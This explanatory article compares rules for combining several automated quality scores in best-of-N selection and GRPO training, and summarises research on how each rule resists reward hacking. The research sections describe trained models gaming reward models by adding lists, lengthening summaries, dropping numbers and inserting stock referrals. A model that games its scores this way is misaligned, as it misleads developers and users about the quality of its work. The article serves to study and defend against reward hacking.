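# Combining several automated quality scores into one selection criterion, and how well the result resists gaming

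## How several scores become one choice

Developers often use automated programs to score outputs on more than one quality, then have to choose a single output. For example, a shop that answers customers' questions with a language model may want replies that state its returns policy correctly and sound friendly. It can have the model write sixteen replies to a question, score each for accuracy with one program and for friendliness with another, combine the two scores into one, and send the reply with the highest combined score. Developers choose translations and robot movements similarly, and they also use combined scores to train models. The rule for combining the scores affects which reply the shop sends, especially when one score can rise without the reply improving.

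Each of the sixteen replies is a candidate. Its accuracy and friendliness numbers are its component scores, and the shop computes a single combined score from them. A component is gameable if it can rise without improvement in the quality it stands for. A friendliness score is gameable, for example, if adding apologies and exclamation marks raises it without making the reply friendlier. To find out whether the selection worked, the shop needs a reference measure that it trusts more than its own scores, such as the judgment of a few employees who read the chosen replies. Reward hacking is a rise in the optimized score without a matching rise in the reference measure.

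Many component scores come from either a reward model or a judge. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on pairs of outputs, labeled by which one people preferred, so that it can score new outputs. A judge is a language model instructed to grade outputs. Judges often use a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one, usually with a weight for each. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics to train models on tasks whose answers a program cannot easily verify. It sorts the criteria into essential ones (critical facts and safety checks), important ones, optional ones (such as style), and pitfalls (common mistakes).

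Best-of-N selection takes the candidate with the highest combined score out of N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as drawing N outputs independently from one model, scoring each, and returning the one with the highest score. The model does not change.

The same combined score can serve as a reward in training. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common method for this. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, each answer receives its combined score r, and the training program computes for each answer

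advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) applies this formula to generated video, where r is a weighted sum of several rewards. Answers that score above the group's mean become more likely, and those below it less likely. GRPO, like best-of-N, compares candidates for the same prompt, but it also changes what the model produces next, whereas best-of-N only selects from a fixed model's outputs.

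### Rules for combining

Let s₁, s₂, …, s_K stand for the component scores of one candidate and S for its combined score. The usual rule is the weighted sum,

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

in which the weight w expresses how much the designer cares about a component. With equal weights it ranks candidates exactly as the plain average does. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard form for rubrics. The judge marks each criterion 1 or 0, the program adds up the weights of the criteria marked 1 (penalties have negative weights), divides by the total of the positive weights, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1.

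A sum lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion with weight 5 and five optional ones with weight 1 each. An answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 0.5 out of 1, and so does an answer that meets all the optional criteria but gets the essential fact wrong. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to summed points partly because quite different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* tells rubric writers that a response is invalid if it omits an essential item. A weighted sum can enforce that rule only if the essential item outweighs all the others combined.

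Compensation can also prevent a candidate from winning under any weights. Suppose the shop has three replies, with accuracy and friendliness scores of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The first is correct but curt, the second is passable on both counts, and the third is warm but wrong. Give accuracy the weight w and friendliness the weight 1 − w. The curt reply scores 10w and the warm one 10(1 − w). Since w and 1 − w cannot both be below one half, one of these two replies always scores at least 5. The balanced reply always scores 4, so it never wins. Geometrically, it lies below the straight line that joins the other two replies, and a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line. A balanced reply of (6, 6) would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

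Weights, then, affect the order of two candidates only when each beats the other on at least one score. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), which grades coding agents on the games they build, averages scores from source code inspection, replay of fixed scenarios, and adaptive playtesting. Its appendix recomputes the ranking for all possible non-negative weights. Of the 36 pairs of agents, 30 keep the same order throughout, because one agent scores at least as high as the other on all three measures. The other six pairs can switch order depending on the weights. For instance, GPT-5.6-Sol beats GPT-5.5 on replay by 56.1 to 51.6 but loses on the other two measures.

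Taking the minimum, S = min(s₁, …, s_K), prevents a high score on one component from making up for a low score on another. It gives the curt reply 0, the warm one 0 and the balanced one 4, so the balanced one wins. A candidate's score rises only if its weakest component improves. Scores above the lowest have no effect, so (4, 4) and (4, 10) tie. The components must also share a common scale, because a score that runs from 0 to 1 will nearly always be lower than one that runs from 0 to 100.

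The difference also affects training. If the three replies form one GRPO group, averaging gives them rewards of 5, 4 and 5 and advantages of +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71, so training makes the balanced reply rarer. The minimum gives rewards of 0, 4 and 0 and advantages of −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71, so training makes it more common. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the balanced reply's one-point deficit under averaging produces an advantage of the same size as its four-point lead under the minimum.

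The product, S = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K, falls between the sum and the minimum, as does the closely related weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight before multiplying. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, a high score can still compensate for a low one, but in proportions instead of points. A candidate that halves one score must double another to keep the same product: (8, 2) ties with (4, 4), while (10, 0) gets zero. *SWE-Game* (2026), another benchmark for agents that program games, uses a weighted sum when the agent builds or ports a game and a product when it repairs a bug. The product has four factors between 0 and 1, which cover restoring what was broken, preserving the rest, and validity. A repair with 0.8 on all four factors earns 41 points out of 100, where an average would give it 80.

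*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking slates (ordered lists of items), rescales each objective within a group of sampled slates, so that the worst slate on that objective gets 0 and the best gets close to 1. A plain product would then give a score of 0 to every slate that came last on any objective, so the system applies a small positive floor before it takes the geometric mean. The size of the floor can change which candidate wins. Rescaled in the same way, the shop's three replies become (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). With equal weights, a floor that raises the zeros to 0.16 makes the lopsided replies tie with the balanced one, since √(1 × 0.16) = 0.4, and with any higher floor they win. *OneTrans-GSR* cautions that the geometric mean does not guarantee improvement on every objective.

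Two further rules treat some failures as disqualifying. Threshold followed by ranking discards every candidate whose score on a named component falls below a cut-off t, and ranks the survivors by another score:

S = s₂ if s₁ ≥ t; otherwise the candidate drops out.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum as the training reward, but sets it to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score between 0.5 and 1. Additional criteria therefore affect the reward only when all the essential criteria, or all but one, are fully met.

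A veto works with yes-or-no checks c, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

S = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) × c₁ × c₂ × …

Under a hard rule, one failed check cancels the credit earned elsewhere. *CARE* (2026) uses such a rule, with checks added to the rubric specifically against reward hacking. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rubric's positive criteria. *CARE* calls hacking "categorically unprofitable" under such a rule, but that is true only of tricks that a check covers, and only when the check gives the right result. In GRPO, a hard rule also means that the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, because all the rewards are zero and none differs from the mean.

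| Rule | Curt (10, 0) | Balanced (4, 4) | Warm (0, 10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 4 | 5 | Curt and warm tie |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 0 | Balanced |
| Product | 0 | 16 | 0 | Balanced |
| Accuracy of at least 3, then friendliness | 0 | 4 | out | Balanced |
| Average, with a veto on accuracy below 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Curt |

Real candidates are rarely so lopsided, and studies differ on how much the choice of rule matters. *MatrixReward* (2026) scores an answer by its distance from an ideal profile of criterion scores and from a worst one. In one of its examples, with identical weights, the weighted average puts one answer ahead by 0.670 to 0.623, while the distance rule puts the other ahead by 0.669 to 0.607. Models trained with the distance rule averaged 63.02 over four benchmarks, against 59.83 with the weighted average. *Grounding the Score* (2026) found a smaller difference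 between rules when combining scores for the successive steps of a solution to pick the best of eight solutions. The geometric mean came first or close to first among five rules, but most of the others gave similar gains.

### What selection gains under normal errors

How much a bad component costs depends on how it varies together with real quality. The simplest model that captures this takes a candidate's true quality V and its combined score S to be jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and any relation between them is a straight line plus scatter). Measure both from their averages, so that a random pick has expected quality 0. For a candidate with score s, the expected quality is then

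E[V | S = s] = Cov(V, S) / Var(S) × s,

where the covariance Cov(V, S) is positive if quality and score tend to be high together. The part of V that this line leaves over is independent of S, so choosing by S leaves it at an average of zero. The highest of N independent scores lies on average SD(S) × m_N above the mean, where SD is the standard deviation and m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Substituting this for s gives

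expected quality of the winner = Cov(V, S) / SD(S) × m_N.

For N = 16, m_N is 1.77. If the score measured quality perfectly, with variance 1, picking the best of 16 would gain 1.77 standard deviations of quality over a random pick.

If a component A equals V plus independent noise, and V and the noise each have variance 1, then A's covariance with V is 1, its standard deviation is √2, and the gain falls to 1.25. The next criterion gives equal weight to A and a gameable component B that is unrelated to V.

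| Combined score | Cov(V, S) | SD(S) | Gain at N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| A + B, SD(B) = 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.02 |
| A + B, SD(B) = 3 | 1 | 3.32 | 0.53 |
| A + B, SD(B) = 3, correlation of B with V = −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.83 | −0.31 |

An unrelated B with the same spread as quality reduces the gain by about a fifth. With three times that spread, it reduces the gain by more than half, because B now supplies 9 of the 11 units of variance in the sum, even though the stated weights have not changed. A component's effective weight, meaning its actual influence on the ranking, depends on its scale and spread as well as its weight in the formula. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) derives a similar dependence for rubric criteria, and a later section covers the measurements.

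In the last row of the table, the shop would do better to pick a reply at random. Such a negative correlation could arise if warm phrases crowd out the details of the returns policy. B is still useful there, because a higher B score tends to mean a worse reply. A designer who knew the correlation could give B a weight of −2/9 for each unit of weight on A and reach a gain of 1.33, a little more than A gives alone.

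The slope derived here agrees with published results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive it for a score that is quality plus independent noise. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the error covary with quality and obtain (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. The numerator is Cov(V, S) and the denominator is Var(S). Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that harder selection keeps raising quality, provided quality varies more than the error. The negatively correlated B breaks that condition, because the total error has a variance of 10 and quality has a variance of 1.

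The number of candidates, N, enters the formula only through m_N, which is 0 for a single draw, 1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The factor multiplying m_N stays fixed, so in this model the gain either rises ever more slowly as N grows, stays at zero, or falls from the start. It never rises and then falls. With the negatively correlated B, the gain falls from the start, and the loss reaches 0.57 at N = 1,000.

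Experiments give the model some support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which also served as the reference measure. The gain in reference score grew with the square root of either the divergence between the optimized model and its starting point or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever was smaller. This law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. For best-of-N, the divergence is roughly log N, and m_N also grows with the square root of log N. They conclude that optimizing a reward resembles choosing among independent normal draws on noisy feedback. But their reference measure was another model, so the fit may not extend to human judgment.

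### When more candidates make the choice worse

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference and optimized against smaller ones, with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. The reference score rose and then fell while the optimized score kept rising. They point out that independent normal noise cannot produce this rise and fall.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that increasing N can lower the winner's expected quality only if average quality falls somewhere as the score rises. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the scores, and mostly on the very top of it. With N = 64, about half of the winners come from the highest-scoring 1 per cent of what the model produces. Let Q(u) be the average quality of candidates at the fraction u of the score ranking, with u = 1 at the top. The winner's expected quality is the integral of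 Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) over u from 0 to 1. As N grows, this puts more weight on the top of the ranking, so expected quality can rise and then fall only if scoring errors are concentrated among the top scores.

Heavy-tailed error is one reason that selecting for very high scores can fail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so huge errors are uncommon but still plausible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a score as quality plus independent error and select everything above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of the selected candidates returns to that of a random pick as the threshold rises, because an enormous score is most likely the result of one enormous error. If the error has light enough tails and quality has no upper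 limit, expected quality grows without bound. Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which quality is bounded, errors have exponential tails, and the gain levels off.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest that when a score's error is heavy-tailed, selecting too small a fraction of candidates may backfire. They put the threshold at √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal over all candidates. At ρ = 0.9, the threshold is about 48 per cent. Best-of-16 keeps roughly the top 6 per cent, so by the same formula it would need a correlation of about 0.998 to avoid falling below the threshold.

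Yet the reward models that researchers have examined do not look heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of token sequences for two open reward models and found scores mostly close to normal, with one ambiguous case. They suspect that the decline in Gao's experiments came from errors that depend on quality, which can do damage even with no heavy tail and no average bias. In their example, quality is standard normal. The score is exact for candidates with quality above 1 or below −1, and candidates in between receive normal noise with variance 4. These assumptions imply an expected quality of about 0.9 for a candidate with a score of 2, 0.45 for a score of 3, and 0.3 for a score of 4, because the top of the ranking fills up with middling candidates whose errors happened to raise their scores. Gui and colleagues prove that even normal errors can make best-of-N worse than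 a random pick if the noise is largest for the worst candidates.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but their theorem also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The responses with the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all in one code-generation benchmark. One of the six improved up to N = 2 and then declined, and three others declined from the first extra candidate on. These results don't rule out problems at larger N, but many systems use no more than 32 responses.

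Nearly all of this theory concerns a single score, and Majka and El-Mhamdi name the aggregation of several metrics as an open problem. Still, the definitions imply that a weighted sum of independent components has an upper tail at least as heavy as that of its heaviest-tailed component, so candidates can reach the top of the ranking on one heavy-tailed score alone. The minimum is large only if every component is large, so one extreme score is not enough. Using components with a fixed maximum, such as ratings out of ten, also removes heavy tails from the sum, but it does not address errors that depend on quality.

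### Noise, shared bias and gaming

The remedy for a faulty score depends on the source of the fault. Averaging reduces noise, which is error that differs at random from one scorer to the next. Replacing the single score A with the average of four scores, each equal to V plus independent noise of variance 1, raises the best-of-16 gain from 1.25 to 1.58. Adding more scorers brings the gain closer to the full 1.77.

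Scorers with a shared bias err in the same direction, for example because they all favour long replies. If every score includes the same added bias, unrelated to V and with variance 1, the gain is 1.02 with one scorer and 1.18 with the average of four. Adding more scorers cannot raise the gain above 1.25, because averaging does not reduce the shared bias. Taking the minimum score does not remove it either, because a bias that raises all the scores of a long reply also raises the lowest one.

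Gaming changes the candidates. Training can make replies stuffed with apologies more common with each round, whereas best-of-N can only pick out the rare ones that already occur. A company that knows the formula behind a ranking also changes the candidates when it works on whichever component is easiest to raise. The designer measured the spread of B and its correlation with quality on ordinary replies, and those measurements may not hold for later replies.

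The combining rules differ in how much they reward inflating one score. If adding exclamation marks raises the balanced reply's scores from (4, 4) to (4, 10), its average rises from 4 to 7, enough to beat a reply that honestly scores (6, 6), but its minimum stays at 4. If the same trick raises the curt reply's scores from (10, 0) to (10, 10), its minimum jumps from 0 to 10. Inflating a score therefore raises the minimum unless another score is already as low. A veto on accuracy makes no difference in either case, because both replies pass it.

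## Several reward models scoring the same answer

In the simplest case, all the component scores estimate the same quality. The shop could train five reward models on the same comparisons of replies, score every reply with all five, and combine the results. Researchers call such a group of models an ensemble. If each model errs on different replies, a reply that one overrates will get an ordinary score from the other four.

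### What an ensemble has to fix

Research on ensembles for language models grew out of the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. They tracked how far selection had moved the answers away from what the model writes unaided, using a standard distance between probability distributions, the KL divergence. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

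KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With d = √KL, the reference score followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α stands for the early gain and β for the damage from over-selection. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it at N = 60,000.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Quality declines slowly as N increases past the peak because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If quality peaked at N = 100, the gain would not fully disappear until N reached about five million. Training can reach much larger divergences because each update starts from the model that the previous update produced.

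Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the reference score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Aouad and colleagues note that Gao's team found no explicit law for the effect of data size. A larger reward model must be built on a larger pretrained language model, which is expensive, but an ensemble can consist of several fine-tuned copies of a small one.

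### Three ways to combine five estimates

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean of the scores and their minimum, which they call the worst case, with a third rule, the variance penalty, which lowers the combined score when the reward models disagree:

S = mean − λ × variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the price of disagreement. The following invented scores for three replies show how the rules differ, with λ = 0.5.

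| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Poor, but one model overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Good, but one model underrates it | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.9 |

The mean puts the poor reply ahead of the ordinary one. If one of five models overrates a reply, the mean rises by a fifth of the error, with no upper limit, so a large enough error can outweigh the other four scores. The worst case does not change. Under the variance penalty, an error of size δ by one model, when the other four agree, changes the combined score by 0.2δ − 0.08δ², so errors below 2.5 still help the reply and larger ones hurt it. The drawback is that both cautious rules rank the third reply below the ordinary one, because they treat one model's unjustified low score as a warning.

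Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a set-up like Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the reference measure. Most of their ensembles contained five reward models of 44 million parameters each. The five shared training data and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments they reversed 25 per cent of the preference labels to match the approximate rate at which human annotators disagree.

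The best-of-N experiments went up to N = 12,500. Without label noise, all three rules improved the final reference score by up to about 30 per cent over the average single reward model, and none showed a decline. With label noise, the improvement reached 70 to 75 per cent, but quality rose and then fell under the mean, while it held steady under the two cautious rules.

Even so, the final choices differed little in quality. At N = 12,500 with noisy labels, the mean's choice beat a single reward model's choice on 57.8 per cent of prompts, compared with 58.3 per cent for the worst case and 58.2 per cent for the variance penalty.

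The choice of rule made more difference in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and very small reward models (7 million parameters), the model trained on the mean won only 50.8 per cent of comparisons against models trained on a single reward model. The model trained on the worst case won 57.9 per cent, and the one trained with the variance penalty won 59.0 per cent. Each figure varied by more than three points depending on which single reward model the opponent was trained on.

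The disagreement among the five members suggests why. During training on the mean, with noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about two and a half times, but by only about 20 per cent when a variance penalty was added. Training on the mean evidently moved the model toward answers that some members overrated.

The cautious rules alone did not prevent the decline during training. Coste and colleagues also had to add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its starting point. With either cautious rule, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also limited real improvement.

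### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate the problem in best-of-N. But their preference labels came from another reward model, and all the members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained network. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used preferences from human annotators and also tested ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

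The experiment used five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size were pretrained from scratch and differed only in their random seed. Fine-tuning each copy five times with different seeds gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks, which were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and summarizing news without factual errors. A "fine-tuning ensemble" combines five reward models from one pretrained copy, and a "pretraining ensemble" combines one from each of the five copies.

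On ordinary test data the 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size they picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each chose the best of the same 16 summaries, they agreed only 40 per cent of the time if they came from different pretrained copies, and 57 per cent if they came from the same copy. Each model also scored its top choices higher than the other models did, and the gap was wider between models from different pretrained copies.

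Using the minimum or median score also required a correction. Training on pairs of answers to the same prompt determines only the differences between scores, so each reward model can end up with a different constant added to all its scores for that prompt. These constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean, because they shift every answer's mean equally, but they can change which answer has the highest minimum, because the model with the lowest constant tends to supply the minimum every time. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

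For the Reddit task they chose the best of 64 summaries and compared it with a summary from the unoptimized model. A larger reward model with 11 billion parameters, T5-XXL, served as the reference measure. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the chosen summary won this often:

| Rule for combining five scores | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
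| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

A single reward model won 85.3 per cent of the time, and the best ensemble lost about a third less often. Switching from fine-tuning seeds to pretraining seeds raised the mean's win rate by 2.7 points, more than the 1.7-point gap between the best and worst rules in the last column. With the smallest reward models, the order changed slightly, and the two cautious rules beat the mean by a point or less.

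The mean does well here, as the normal model of the previous section would predict for independent errors of equal size. Under that model, picking the best of 16 answers gains about 1.61 with the mean of five scores and about 1.47 with the minimum, because the mean uses all five scores while the minimum depends on whichever model errs furthest downward. A more cautious criterion, such as the minimum, helps when an occasional error is very large, as when training has favored answers that one model overrates.

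In reinforcement learning, the reference score often fell as training went on, most often with single reward models and least often with pretraining ensembles. Measured reward hacking was higher when the reference was PaLM-2-Large, a language model that had not seen the preference data, than when it was T5-XXL, which had been trained on the same data as the reward models. Shared training data can give a reference measure the same errors as the scores it is used to check.

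Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for kinds of gaming that the whole ensemble failed to prevent. After training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. News summaries, which the training rewarded for factual accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contradict its source.

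Neither the mean nor the minimum removes these shared biases. A variance penalty doesn't remove them either, because the models agree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

Ensembles that need less compute do not solve this problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several from earlier work: multiple output layers on one shared network, small sets of add-on weights, and a single reward model made by averaging the parameters of several. It reports that add-on weights resisted reward hacking better than extra output layers did. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the work on add-on weights and averaged parameters had used only models that shared the same pretraining.

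### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A different approach is to measure directly how unfamiliar an answer is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a single reward model and a small second network, the predictor. They train the predictor on typical answers to reproduce the values inside one of the reward model's layers. On similar answers its predictions are accurate, and on unusual ones they are poor. The selection score is

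S = r − λ × (prediction error)²,

where r is the reward model's score. The method belongs to the same family as the variance penalty, which reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism: when a score is uncertain, select on a low estimate of it. Because the uncertainty does not come from disagreement between reward models, the penalty can still apply where an entire ensemble would be wrong together.

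Yu and colleagues sampled N answers, up to 512, from a language model with 3 billion parameters and checked the chosen answer against the known solution. They had trained the predictor only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct at N = 512, with the highest percentage at any N in brackets.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
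|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 81.1 (82.6) | 80.3 (81.3) |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5 (11.5) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.9 (13.6) |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 1.7 (17.3) | 11.0 (18.5) | 22.1 (22.9) |

The penalty nearly removed the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer worked best, and adding the reward model's score made the choice worse, so the score deserved little or no weight there. Choosing typical answers may also work better on reasoning problems, where many correct solutions look alike, than on tasks where the best answer is unusual. The predictor needs only prompts and the model's answers, not quality labels, but a developer still needs some answers of known quality to know how much weight to give the penalty.

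### Requiring every quality at once

Reward models that measure different qualities raise the problem of compensation again. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but transform each reward before adding. They call an answer good on some quality if people would prefer it to a reference answer that is just good enough. For a reward model trained on pairs of answers, the estimated probability of that is

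p = σ(r − r_ref), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the answer's reward and r_ref is the reference answer's. The transformed reward is log p. Adding two such rewards ranks answers by the product p₁ × p₂, as the product rule does. If the judgments of the two qualities are independent for a given answer, p₁ × p₂ is the probability that the answer is good on both. Ranking by the sum therefore works like a logical AND.

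Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers. The first has a probability of 0.9 of being good on each of two qualities. The second has 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The raw rewards, measured from the reference answer, are log(p/(1 − p)), or about 2.20 and 2.20 for the first answer and −0.20 and 4.60 for the second, so the answers tie at 4.39. The transformed rewards add up to −0.21 for the first answer and −0.81 for the second, which correspond to probabilities of 0.81 and 0.45 of being good on both qualities, so the first answer ranks higher.

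The transformation also limits how much an inflated score can add to the sum. Since log p can never exceed zero, a component already at p = 0.9 can add at most 0.11 more, however high its raw reward climbs. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 requires the raw reward to rise by 2.3 but adds only 0.009 to the transformed reward. When a reward falls below the reference, the sum drops by nearly as much as it would with raw rewards. Gaming a weak component can still work, because it has more room to rise.

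In the experiments, two 220-million-parameter reward models scored dialogue answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw rewards, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model rated it above the unoptimized model's median on both qualities.

With best-of-N, for N up to 191, the transformed sum won more often than the raw sum. Its chosen answers also tended to have similar scores on the two rewards, while the raw sum often chose answers that were strong on one quality and weak on the other. The same held early in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues credit this advantage mainly to the AND effect, because a model that has barely changed from its starting point has had little chance to exploit the scores. As training continued, the win rate under the raw sum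 fell and the gap grew much wider.

This test somewhat favours the transformed sum, because it defines success as being good on both qualities. But the transformation also helped in training on a single reward. Models trained on the transformed reward used fewer lists to appear helpful and fewer stock referrals to doctors or lawyers to appear harmless. Best-of-N with one reward would not benefit, because the transformation does not change the order of the candidates.

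If the reference value is too low, nearly every answer counts as good and the differences between their transformed rewards vanish. A value that is too high makes the transformed reward rise almost in step with the raw one, so a high score from one reward model can again offset a low score from another. Wang and colleagues found that when every prompt had the same reference value, training for helpfulness went worse with the transformed reward than with the raw one. For the combined reward in best-of-N, they set each prompt's reference value to the estimated median reward of the unoptimized model's answers.

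### Selecting less hard and fitting the weights

With a few trusted labels, a developer can also adjust how strongly the scores drive the choice. In soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues use against reward hacking, candidate i wins with probability

exp(λrᵢ) / (exp(λr₁) + … + exp(λr_N)).

For three candidates with scores of 1, 2 and 3, and λ = 1, the selection probabilities are 9, 24 and 67 per cent. At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues find the best λ using a set of answers that have both reward model scores and trusted scores. They increase λ until a higher reward model score no longer goes with higher quality among the selected answers.

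One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with the score made misleading only for the top 5 per cent. From about N = 50, soft selection with the best λ achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. With reward models trained as in Coste's experiments, soft selection reached peak quality without the subsequent decline. In runs where the reward model favoured worse answers throughout, the best λ was zero. The method was designed for a single score and can be applied unchanged to a combined one, but it only controls how far to trust the combined score as a whole.

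Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, fit a separate weight for each component. Their "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", or SLOP, ranks answers by a weighted sum of scores from m models. The scores can be rewards or the log-probabilities that language models assign to an answer. The weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. The fitting procedure has five steps:

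1. Draw n candidate answers to each of k calibration prompts from one language model, here model 1.
2. Score every candidate with all m models, and obtain a trusted grade g for each.
3. Start with all the weights ω₁ to ω_m equal to 1.
4. For each candidate compute a = ω₁s₁ + … + ω_m s_m − s₁, and turn the values for each prompt into selection probabilities as in soft best-of-N. The subtraction allows for the fact that model 1, by writing the candidates, has already favoured the ones it finds likely.
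5. Calculate the average grade that these probabilities would achieve, subtract an optional penalty for large weights, and adjust the weights to increase the result. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

The system can then sample an answer using the fitted probabilities or take the one with the highest a. The main test used 200 GSM8K questions for fitting and 1,119 others for evaluation. Four language models scored the answers by their average log-probability per token, and each in turn generated the candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over N from 20 to 200.

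| Model writing the answers | Random answer | All weights 1 | Best simple best-of-N | Fitted weights, highest a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

"Best simple best-of-N" is the most successful of several versions that used one model's score or the plain sum of the scores. Fitting the weights beat it by 1.4 to 3.4 points when the three weaker models wrote the answers, and made no real difference when Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest, wrote them. When Qwen2 wrote the answers, the fitted weights were 35.0 for Phi-3.5-mini, 1.9 for Qwen3, −2.4 for Qwen2 and −9.4 for Gemma. Much of the gain over equal weights therefore came from learning which model's score to rely on.

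Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino also calculate the value of adding more models in a simplified setting with two possible answers. If m equally reliable models have errors with correlation η, together they are worth as much as

m / (1 + η(m − 1))

models with uncorrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Fitted weights can shift influence toward models whose errors differ, but if every model overrates lists by the same amount, no set of weights can separate that error from real quality.

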